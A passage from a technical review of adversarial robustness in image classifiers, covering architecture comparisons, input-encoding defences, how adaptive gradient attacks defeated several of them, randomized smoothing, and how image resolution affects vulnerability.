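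This lets researchers assess wide convolutional layers separately from the pooling and strides that follow them. A layer that scores badly has arranged its information poorly for robust classification, even if it has not discarded any. A bad score alone does not prove that convolution is the cause, because a fully connected layer can also magnify useless values.

Other studies point to different parts of the network as the source of the weakness. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* applied adversarial training to only part of a network and found that all layers contributed to robustness, but the earlier ones contributed more. By contrast, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports that when an attack fooled a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the network's intermediate layers still largely represented the image's original category.

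These findings are compatible, because the first concerns where training can add robustness and the second concerns where an attack on an ordinary network takes effect. The second finding does not mean that the intermediate layers are safe. Attacks aimed at one intermediate layer had little effect on the others, but an attacker who knows which layer a classifier uses can target that layer.

### Convolutional networks and their rivals under similar training

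Theory gives some reason to doubt that convolution is a major cause of fragility. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the same growth in vulnerability for untrained fully connected and convolutional networks, and Daniely and Mehalel's theorem gives convolutional networks the rate already known for fully connected ones. Daniely also proved that, for activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, adversarial examples still exist when only the first layer is convolutional and the rest is any layered network, whatever its width or depth. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a matching lower bound on the distance from a typical input to its nearest adversarial example.

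These results describe networks with random weights, whereas the argument about dots concerns how training changes the weights. Two architectures that are equally fragile before training can have different decision boundaries afterward. Even if their fragility grows at the same rate with image size, one architecture can be several times as robust as the other at every size.

Comparisons of trained networks are more relevant, provided that the training is the same. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Yutong Bai and others that compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, using the same optimiser, training schedule and image alterations for both. When the ResNet was trained with the stronger recipe normally used for transformers, its adversarial robustness became indistinguishable from the transformer's. The transformer still did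 better on corrupted and unusual pictures, an advantage that Bai and others attributed to self-attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites a 2022 study by Mo and others, in which ordinarily trained transformers were not necessarily more robust to attacks than convolutional networks.

This weakens the last row of the comparison by Singla and colleagues, where transformers were more robust than ResNets, but affects their MNIST padding experiment less. Replacing convolution with self-attention does not remove all shift invariance. Transformers learn some of it from the training images, as their consistency of around 80% shows. Comparing the two architectures therefore tests whether convolution is a bad choice in practice, but is weaker evidence about the effect of invariance itself.

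Adversarial training does not consistently favor convolutional networks or transformers. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) applied the same kind of adversarial training to many designs and found that convolutional networks resisted L-infinity attacks better than transformers. PVTv2, a transformer, and CoAtNet, which combines convolution with self-attention, did best when designs were scored by their worst result across several kinds of attack. The choice of architecture changed the results by up to about 20 percentage points.

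More recent results also favour convolution. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared ways of adapting pretrained networks to new tasks with adversarial training. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had the best overall score, and convolutional designs came first on every dataset. But scores also depended heavily on the fine-tuning procedure. The best score with the most effective procedure was 61% higher than with one alternative and 53% higher than with another.

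Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report figures for four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255. Swin-L is a transformer that applies self-attention within local windows. The last column gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, also at 4/255.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
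|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The transformer's lead in the first two rows may not come from its architecture, because ViT-B/16 has almost twice as many parameters as ResNet-101, which also had a shorter training schedule with weaker image alterations. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a fairer pair, since they are nearly the same size and both trained for 300 passes through the data with similar methods. Swin-L, the transformer, leads by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 pictures. The two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, differ by 17.9 points.

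## The view that a different encoding would make classifiers robust

An ordinary classifier, whatever its architecture, receives raw pixel intensities, so even a change of one 8-bit step in a pixel value reaches its first layer intact. The last of the five views is that this encoding makes classifiers vulnerable to attack. Photographs vary in few ways compared with their number of pixels, and Maiya and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet barely needed the highest quarter of frequencies. If recognition needs only part of the information in the pixels, and attackers mainly alter the rest, an encoding that discards the rest should remove the attack before it reaches the network.

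The idea also appeals to engineers because a fixed encoding can go in front of an existing network and takes little compute, while adversarial training requires computing a new attack on every batch of images. The rule for a fixed encoding is chosen in advance by a designer, whereas an image tokeniser learns its codes from data.

### How the encodings work

The simplest encoding uses fewer intensity levels. If a program rounds each value to the nearest of eight levels spaced 0.143 apart, the values 0.40, 0.43 and 0.48 all become 0.429. A small change disappears unless it moves a value past the midpoint between two levels.

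JPEG compression rounds wave strengths instead of pixel values. The encoder represents each block of 8×8 pixels as a sum of 64 waves, divides the strength of each wave by a step size, and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine waves than for broad ones, so compression mostly removes fine detail.

A designer can also work with the wave strengths, or cosine coefficients, of the whole picture. One method keeps only the largest coefficients, sets the others to zero and converts the result back into pixels. Discarding coefficients is essential because the cosine transform alone only rotates pixel space.

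Thermometer coding writes each intensity as a row of on-off switches. With ten switches, the first turns on at 0.1, the second at 0.2, and so on, so 0.63 becomes 1111110000. The share of switches that are on equals the intensity rounded down to a tenth. But the network learns a separate weight for each switch, so it can respond non-linearly to intensity from its first layer. Thermometer coding is meant to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. It turns the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour picture into 30,720.

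The last method gives the network the same picture at several resolutions. Shrinking a 32×32 picture to 4×4 averages blocks of 64 pixels, which cancels out most fine patterns. These patterns remain in the full-size copy, but the network can compare that copy with the coarse one.

### Why rounding does not stop an attack

Take a picture whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and round it to eight levels. An attacker who raises every value by 8/255, or 0.031, changes the level of only 22% of them, because the rest are too far from a midpoint. But each value that does change level jumps by 0.143, about four and a half times as far as the attacker moved it. The average change after rounding is 0.22 × 0.143, or 0.031, which is the same as before. If Q is the rounding rule and x is spread evenly over the range, then apart from small effects at the two ends,

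$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x+\varepsilon)-Q(x)\big]=\varepsilon$$

for any number of levels. An attack on a neuron with weights of ±1/√d therefore still shifts its total by about ε√d, or 1.74 at 32×32.

Rounding pixel values can help when few of them lie near the midpoint between two levels. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are almost black or almost white, so if each is rounded to 0 or 1, an attacker must change most of them by nearly 0.5 to alter their rounded values. Photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding protects them much less.

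JPEG's larger steps look more promising. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the finest wave in a block has a step of 99 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a strength of zero stays at zero unless it changes by at least 49.5. If an attacker changes all 64 pixels by eight levels with random signs, each wave's strength typically changes by only about 8, and rounding removes most of the fine part. If the signs instead match those of the finest wave, its strength changes by about 53, which is just enough to survive rounding. Broad waves are easier to alter. Brightening the whole block by eight levels changes its flat component's strength by 64, or four of the table's steps of 16. JPEG therefore removes a lot of high-frequency noise but leaves room for low-frequency attacks. Maiya and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet networks already concentrate on low and middle frequencies.

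### Defences that hid the gradient

Rounding also made some of these encodings look much more robust than they were. A rounded value stays constant as the original changes, then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The input gradient of the encoder and network together is therefore also zero, and a gradient-based attack has no direction in which to change the image.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this a shattered gradient in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They described two other ways to hide a gradient: adding randomness, which makes any single measurement of the gradient unreliable, and passing the picture through a very long computation, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. Of the nine defences they examined from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, seven relied on hidden gradients. They defeated six of these completely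 and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

To attack an encoder g in front of a network f, they ran the picture forwards through the real encoder and the real network. When working backwards to find the gradient, they treated the encoder as if it returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This is a reasonable approximation when the encoded picture closely resembles the original. Suppose the encoder rounds to the nearest tenth, so that 0.62 becomes 0.6 and the true gradient is zero. If the approximate gradient indicates that a higher value would increase the loss, the attacker raises 0.62 to 0.651, which the encoder rounds to 0.7.

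For encoders whose output doesn't resemble the input, such as thermometer coding, the attacker computes the backward pass through a smooth function with similar outputs. The resulting gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real encoder. Using the smooth function in both passes made the attack on thermometer coding many times less effective. For random encoders, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

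Thermometer coding without adversarial training fell to 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), a blog post about the paper, describes gradient shattering as the core of that defence. A set of input transformations designed for ImageNet also fell to 0% when the root-mean-square change per value was 0.005, slightly more than one 8-bit step. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% robust accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in it.

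"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" also lists signs that a defense may only be obscuring gradients. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without access to the network's weights may beat one with full access. Random search may find adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. An attack that can change the image without limit may fail on some images, although it could simply replace each one with an image from another category.

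A defence can also look strong without hiding its gradient, if its designers never attack it directly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes one that compressed each image by keeping only its largest cosine coefficients, then trained its classifier on the results. The defence targeted L0 attacks, which limit the number of pixels that change but not the size of each change. Its designers made adversarial examples for an unprotected classifier and showed that the compression made them ineffective. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with up to 55 altered pixels, although other researchers had found that altering 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit.

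The re-evaluation attacked the encoder and classifier as a single function. Every step had a usable gradient, so a standard L0 attack worked without further changes. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a classifier with no defence. The encoding stopped attacks designed for another classifier but gave no measurable protection against an attacker who knew about it.

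### A stack of resolutions and a vote among layers

A defence proposed in 2024 combined several resolutions with a vote among the layers of a network. Its two designers took their inspiration partly from biology. Human eyes make small movements all the time and their signals are noisy, and the designers believed that a robust classifier should imitate both. For CIFAR pictures, the method has four steps:

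1. Make copies of the picture at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, with random shifts of up to three pixels and random noise with a typical size of 0.2. Stack the copies as 12 channels and enlarge them to 224×224 to suit the network.
2. Take a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet and continue its training on these stacks, with very small steps and no adversarial training.
3. Fit a separate linear classifier to the output of each intermediate layer.
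4. Combine the scores from these classifiers by a rule called CrossMax.

The coarsest copy should be hard to attack. It has only 48 values, so for a neuron that reads only this copy, with weights of ±1/√48, ε√d is 0.22 instead of 1.74. But a 4×4 picture shows too little to identify most objects reliably, so an accurate network must also use the larger copies, which an attacker can exploit.

The vote relies on the earlier finding that an attack on the final layer leaves the intermediate layers largely representing the original category. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that a very confident layer cannot outweigh the others. It then subtracts each category's highest score across the layers, so that one layer's high score cannot decide the result. Finally, it takes a middling score for each category, such as the median or the third highest.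 In one test at 4/255, the two subtractions in this order gave 22% robust accuracy, while no other arrangement of them exceeded 4%.

The designers reported the following results under AutoAttack at 8/255, using its version for random classifiers.

| Network | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution stack only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
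| Stack with CrossMax across layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |

These figures were remarkable for networks without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench ranking then scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, but the claimed protection was much larger than that. Attacks on the defended networks also produced changes that looked to people like the target category, which seemed to confirm that the networks used the same features as people.

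An independent team then tested the defence with adaptive attacks and found that its randomness and its vote hid the gradient. The vote takes a median, which depends on only one or two of its inputs at a time, so its gradient gives no direction for changing the scores from the other layers. The team used standard techniques against hidden gradients and reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

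Those are the team's revised figures. The first version reported robustness near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its budget, and the team acknowledged the mistake. Fort, one of the defence's two designers, found that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's limit of 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of the original picture. The largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 by the end.

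Fort also pointed out that the team had tested a demonstration version of the defence. With a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, using his own adaptive attack at 8/255. The two results don't conflict, since they concern different models, and either accuracy could drop if someone finds a better attack. Even 20% is less than half of what the designers first reported. The defence does seem to make a network somewhat more robust than ordinary training, which usually leaves almost no robust accuracy at this budget, but the evidence no longer suggests that it comes close to the best adversarially trained networks.

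Fort also replied that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network, because they mislead people too. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of categories. Most people called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the network did. This shows that a change of 8/255 can sometimes affect what people see in a very small picture, but not how often, since he presented only two pictures and limited the possible answers. An attack's resemblance to its target category is also a poor guide to robustness, because attacks on the networks that the independent team broke had the same resemblance.

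### The same budget in two bases

The encodings so far try to remove an attacker's change. Writing the budget itself in different coordinates raises a separate problem, because it alters which pictures the attacker may use. A row of four pixels is enough to show this. The cosine transform preserves L2 length, but not the largest single change:

| Change | Change to the four pixels | Change to the four wave strengths | L2 |
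|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel equally | ε, ε, ε, ε | 2ε, 0, 0, 0 | 2ε |
| Raise every wave strength equally | 1.92ε, −0.38ε, 0.38ε, 0.08ε | ε, ε, ε, ε | 2ε |

An L-infinity budget of ε on the pixels limits each pixel's change to ε but allows much larger changes to the strengths of a few of the cosine waves that make up the picture. The same budget on the wave strengths instead allows large changes to a few pixels. This mismatch grows with the size of the picture. In one channel of a 32×32 picture, brightening every pixel by ε changes the lowest wave strength by 32ε, and changing every wave strength by ε, with suitable signs, can change a corner pixel by about 26ε.

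In *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (2020), Awasthi, Yu and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, one against L-infinity attacks on the pixels and the other against L-infinity attacks on the cosine coefficients. They then tested each network against both kinds of attack. Their stated L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.06 in either basis.

| Adversarial training | Attacked in pixels | Attacked in cosine coefficients | Unaltered pictures |
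|---|---|---|---|
| In pixels | 44.0% | 27.3% | 80.2% |
| In cosine coefficients | 11.8% | 51.9% | 74.9% |

Each network resisted the attacks it had trained on and did much worse against the others. The cosine-trained network looks more robust than the other when tested in its own basis but much weaker when tested in pixels, so a claim of robustness means little if the basis isn't specified.

Both networks in the experiment took ordinary pixels as input and differed in the altered images used to train them, so the experiment does not compare two input encodings. To attack the cosine coefficients, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues placed a cosine transform and its inverse in front of the network and changed the values between them. Without an attack, the two operations cancel out.

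The choice of basis should make no difference to L2 attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it made almost none. A network trained on L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity attacks in both bases kept 71.3% accuracy against L2 attacks on the pixels and 71.2% against L2 attacks on the coefficients. On MNIST, however, the corresponding figures were 71.8% and 84.5%. One possible reason is that the cosine attack clips pixels to the range 0 to 1 only after computing its change, which matters more when most pixels are already at 0, as they are in MNIST.

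Training on several kinds of attack also reduced the mismatch for L-infinity budgets. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues gave each of the six combinations of norm and basis a weight, chose one at random for each batch of images, and raised its weight when the network did badly against it on held-out images. The network reached 39.1% robust accuracy against L-infinity attacks on the pixels and 42.3% against those on the coefficients. These figures were about 5 and 10 points lower than those of the networks trained specifically against each attack, but the network had no comparable weakness to either one. Training took 9.5 hours, compared with 7.7 for pixel attacks alone.

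### A provable gain from discarding dimensions

The best evidence for re-encoding comes from a guarantee, which no later attack can overturn. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) start from randomised smoothing. This method classifies many copies of a picture, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has a typical size of σ per value, and the two most frequent answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change with an L2 norm below

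$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. In practice, a program estimates these probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

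More noise gives a larger guarantee as long as the network still recognises the picture. Noise in all d directions has a length of about σ√d. If an encoder first projects the picture onto s directions that contain most of its variation, the remaining noise has a length of only about σ√s. The designer can then raise σ by a factor of up to √(d/s) and keep the picture recognisable. The projection also removes any change perpendicular to the s directions, so an attacker can no longer exploit the weights that ordinary training leaves unchanged in the perpendicular directions.

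Awasthi, Jain and colleagues projected each colour channel of CIFAR pictures onto its 200 main directions out of 1,024, which allows up to 2.3 times as much noise. In practice, about half of that extra factor worked best. On CIFAR-10, both their method and the leading smoothing method could guarantee correct answers for at least 35% of pictures against changes with an L2 norm of up to 1. Their network classified about 65% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 50% for the older method. Against very small changes, the older method did better because the projection discards some useful detail.

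Encoding helped here, but it did not replace adversarial training, which both methods used on the smoothed classifier. The robustness guarantee comes from the noise.

The gain is harder to extend to L-infinity budgets. Without a projection, an L2 guarantee of 1 at 32×32 becomes an L-infinity guarantee of 1/√3,072, or about 4.6/255. A projection onto 600 directions in total could at best raise this to 1/√600, or 10.4/255, but only if no change within the L-infinity budget aligns too closely with the directions the projection keeps. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues searched for suitable projections in the cosine basis and improved the guarantee in that basis. Their L-infinity result therefore limits the change to each wave strength, which covers a different set of pictures from the usual pixel budget, as the four-pixel example shows.

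### Attacks that come after compression

An encoding protects a classifier only if the attacker's change has to pass through it. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that alter a picture after a service has compressed it. They report that compression makes such attacks more effective. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at matching budgets. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack.

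| Budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

The attack is never less effective with compression, but the difference is usually only a few percentage points. Evans and colleagues say that the gap widens as the budget grows, yet in these figures the gap for FGSM narrows from 3.9 points to 0.7. Some of the gap must come from errors that compression causes even without an attack. On ImageNet, fairly strong JPEG compression alone lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%.

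Their ImageNet results look more dramatic. PGD left the ResNet-50 with 9.7% accuracy on uncompressed images and 1.0% on compressed ones. But the default settings they list give the attack after compression a larger budget (0.02, or about 5/255, compared with 2/255) and more steps (ten compared with five). If these settings apply to the ImageNet tests, much of the difference could come from the stronger attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks give a fairer comparison because the stated budget is 8/255 throughout. Compressing the images before PGD lowered these networks' accuracy by a further 4.5 to 8.2 points.

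Evans and colleagues attribute the effect to a shrinking region of correct answers around each picture. They took 100 correctly classified pictures, altered each one in two directions, compressed the altered versions and recorded the network's answers. The share of correct answers fell as compression increased. However, the test compressed pictures after altering them, while their attack alters pictures after compression. The networks also had no extra training on compressed pictures, so part of the shrinkage may reflect unfamiliar input. Such training might reduce the shrinkage.

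Their supporting proof also has a gap. It assumes a limit on how fast the encoder's output and the network's scores can change, then concludes that the nearest error is at most a certain distance away. But such a limit guarantees that the nearest error is at least that far away. JPEG also breaks the assumption, because its rounding makes the output jump.

With the order reversed, FGSM lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 23.4%, and compressing the altered images afterwards raised it to 45.9%. A table in the paper gives 10.0%, not 23.4%, for what appears to be the same attack without compression. The attack was not designed to account for the later compression, so this recovery is the same kind of evidence that the designers of the early defences relied on.

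## Does robustness fall as image resolution rises?

Shrinking a picture is the simplest encoding that discards detail, so it can test whether a large number of pixels makes classifiers fragile. In most experiments with ordinary training, networks that work on smaller pictures are harder to fool when the size of the change per pixel value is held fixed. The fragility at higher resolution comes from the classifiers that training produces rather than from the resolution itself, because a robust classifier for small pictures can always be turned into an equally robust one for large pictures.

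### Copying every pixel

Enlarging every picture by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels adds no information. A classifier for the enlarged pictures can average each block and pass the result to a network f trained on the original pictures.

If an attacker changes the values in one block by Δ₁, Δ₂, and so on, the value that reaches f changes by their average, which obeys two limits:

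$$|\bar\Delta|\le\max_j|\Delta_j|\qquad\qquad \bar\Delta^2\le\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{j=1}^{b^2}\Delta_j^2$$

The change that reaches f is therefore no larger than the original attack in L-infinity or MSE. An attacker can meet both limits by taking a successful attack on the small picture and copying each pixel's change to every pixel in the corresponding block. The block-averaging classifier is exactly as robust as f in both measures. In L2 it is b times as robust, because this copying multiplies the L2 norm of the change by b.

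The same reasoning applies to real photographs if the small pictures are block averages of the large ones. At a fixed L-infinity or MSE budget, the best possible robust accuracy cannot fall as resolution rises, provided that the larger size is a whole multiple of the smaller. (The concentration bound does not contradict this, because copied pixels leave the pictures with no volume in the larger cube.)

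Training may not find such a classifier. If f gives a pixel weight w, block averaging gives each of its b² copies weight w/b², so the sum of the absolute weights stays the same. In an untrained network on the enlarged pictures, that sum is b times as large, matching the √d growth derived earlier.

### Enlarged CIFAR-10 and reduced ImageNet

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They enlarged the 32×32 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, then trained a separate convolutional network, with the same number of parameters, for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. The filters for larger images had gaps between their weights, so each filter covered about the same part of the scene at every size.

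Image size did not affect accuracy on unaltered images. But after ordinary training, the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient grew in proportion to √d, and so did the share of images on which an attack could fool the network. Stronger adversarial training slowed and eventually stopped this growth, at about the point where accuracy on unaltered images began to fall. For a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had learned to average the blocks.

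On training pictures, the gradients shrank during training and became independent of image size, even without adversarial training, but on test pictures they kept growing in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to return to its large initial gradients away from the training pictures. Stopping training early made the networks less vulnerable but slightly less accurate.

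The attack budget in this experiment was only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of an 8-bit step, so rounding to whole intensity levels would erase the changes. The results therefore test the theory about gradients better than they predict robustness at a budget of 8/255.

Real photographs contain more detail at higher resolution, unlike images enlarged by copying pixels. In a second experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged ImageNet categories into 12 groups with about 80,000 pictures at 256×256, and reduced these to smaller sizes. After ordinary training, networks were again more vulnerable on larger images. But adversarial training now gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size pictures than on the reduced ones, because the extra detail was useful to a network trained to resist attacks.

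### Three collections of pictures at four sizes

The largest study of resolution is the one by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who trained 192 networks. They started from three collections of large pictures and reduced each to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 categories.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

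For each collection and image size, they used four architectures: ResNet-50, two smaller convolutional networks (MobileNet and EfficientNet), and a fixed CLIP image encoder followed by a small trained classifier. Each architecture had four versions: one without a defence, and one each with JPEG compression, a learned denoiser and adversarial training. Each network received images of only one size.

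The researchers attacked each picture using PGD with small steps and practically no limit on the total change, stopping as soon as the network made an error. This estimates the smallest change that fools the network on that picture. They then recorded the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly.

On Food-30, this MSE fell with every increase in size for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. The table gives the figures for the most robust network at each size, along with the corresponding L2 lengths, calculated as √(d × MSE).

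| Pictures | Measure | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | MSE × 100,000 | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 |
| VegSeed | L2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | MSE × 100,000 | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.66 |
| Food-30 | L2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | MSE × 100,000 | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| ResynthDB | L2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

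On VegSeed, the typical (root-mean-square) change per value fell from 6.6 steps on the 8-bit scale at 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400. The dip in L2 length at 128 pixels may come from a change of architecture, since the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. The most robust network was adversarially trained in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels.

Attacks towards a chosen wrong category also became easier. On VegSeed, averaged over the target categories, they needed 3.8 times the MSE of an unrestricted attack at 64 pixels but 2.3 times at 400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it fell, then rose to 3.9 at 400 pixels, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues think the changes are too small to give reliable ratios.

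### Why the networks got worse

A 400×400 image has 39 times as many values, d, as a 64×64 image. If the networks had averaged blocks, the MSE would have stayed constant and the L2 length would have grown 6.25-fold. If they had followed the theory for untrained networks, with outputs of the same size, the L2 length would have stayed constant and the MSE would have fallen 39-fold. The most robust networks were between these two cases, with the MSE falling 15-fold on VegSeed, about 6-fold on Food-30 and 22-fold on ResynthDB.

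Block averaging also provides a standard for judging them. Averaging 4×4 blocks turns a 256-pixel picture into a 64-pixel one. A 256-pixel classifier that did this could have kept about the same MSE on VegSeed as the 64-pixel network, which is nine times what the trained 256-pixel network achieved. It would have paid for this with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the networks for small pictures were generally less accurate. (The match is approximate because the study reduced its pictures by bilinear interpolation, which weights nearby pixels by distance.)

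Adversarial training in this study may also have been weaker for large pictures. It used up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If that is the L2 length of each step, as is usual for L2 attacks, training could move a picture by an L2 distance of at most 2 at any resolution. The largest possible MSE was then 0.00033 for 64×64 pictures but only 0.000008 for 400×400 pictures. Training with the same change per pixel value at every resolution might have reduced the fall in robustness, as it did in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

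The convolutional networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose filters suit objects of a certain size in pixels. A filter covers a smaller part of the scene in a larger picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not describe any adjustment for this.

The CLIP results show that a larger network input cannot be the whole explanation. CLIP resizes every picture to 224×224 before encoding it, yet without any defence, its MSE on Food-30 fell from 0.0000040 at 64 pixels to 0.0000006 at 400. One likely reason is that a change to a 64-pixel picture becomes smooth when the picture is enlarged, whereas an attacker who starts with a larger picture can also use fine patterns.

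*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tested the effect of resolution on detectors that flag pictures from unfamiliar categories. Their vision transformer needs pictures of 224 or 384 pixels a side, so the researchers enlarged 32×32 CIFAR pictures to fit. They attacked the pictures either before or after enlarging them, and found the small ones harder to attack. With an L-infinity budget and bilinear enlargement, attacking the small picture can never be easier in principle, because enlarging it never increases the size of the attacker's change. Part of the effect of resolution therefore comes from the attacker's freedom to use fine detail, even when the network stays the same.

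The ResynthDB results show that the effect of resolution depends heavily on the task. For an undefended ResNet-50, the perturbation's MSE fell 132-fold as resolution rose, enough that its L2 length also fell, from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution may do more harm when a classifier relies on weak cues. Telling image generators apart probably requires faint traces that an attacker can easily alter.

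### What the concentration bound says about these pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured how much of pixel space each category fills. They drew the smallest box around its pictures, with sides along the principal axes of the data, and defined

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{d}$$

The volume is then e^(−λd), and the typical side length of the box (the geometric mean) is e^(−λ). A box around fewer images than dimensions would have zero volume, so they used smaller images and made at least 30,000 per category by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals.

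| Average λ per category | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 at 32×32 to 0.05 at 96×96, compared with 1 for the whole cube. The volume would fall exponentially as d grows even if λ were constant, and here λ rises as well. Some of the rise may be an artefact, because d is 27,648 at 96×96 and 30,000 pictures are barely enough to measure the width of the box in that many directions. But the volumes are tiny even at 32×32, where this problem is much smaller.

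A category's peak density is at least 1 divided by the volume of its box, or e^(λd). With this value, the concentration bound guarantees an error or a nearby adversarial example with a probability of at most

$$1-\frac{e^{\,d(\lambda-\pi\,\mathrm{MSE})}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\times\mathrm{MSE}}}$$

For VegSeed at 32×32, with an MSE of 0.0001, the exponent is 3,072 × (0.80 − 0.0003), or about 2,457. This makes the expression a negative number with more than a thousand digits, so the bound is uninformative. The bound becomes informative only at an MSE of roughly λ/π, which is 0.25 at 32×32 and 0.93 at 96×96. For comparison, replacing one picture of random noise with another gives an MSE of only 0.17.

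The measured attacks are thousands of times smaller than the bound requires, so this theorem does not explain why MSE falls as resolution rises.

### Which measure tracks visibility

As image resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the most robust VegSeed networks became 15 times easier to fool as measured by MSE, but 1.6 times harder as measured by L2 length. Both figures describe the same attacks, so whether robustness falls depends on which measure a fair comparison should hold constant.

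A fixed L2 length is a poor choice for finding changes that people would not notice, because an attacker who spreads it evenly over a larger image has to change each pixel much less.

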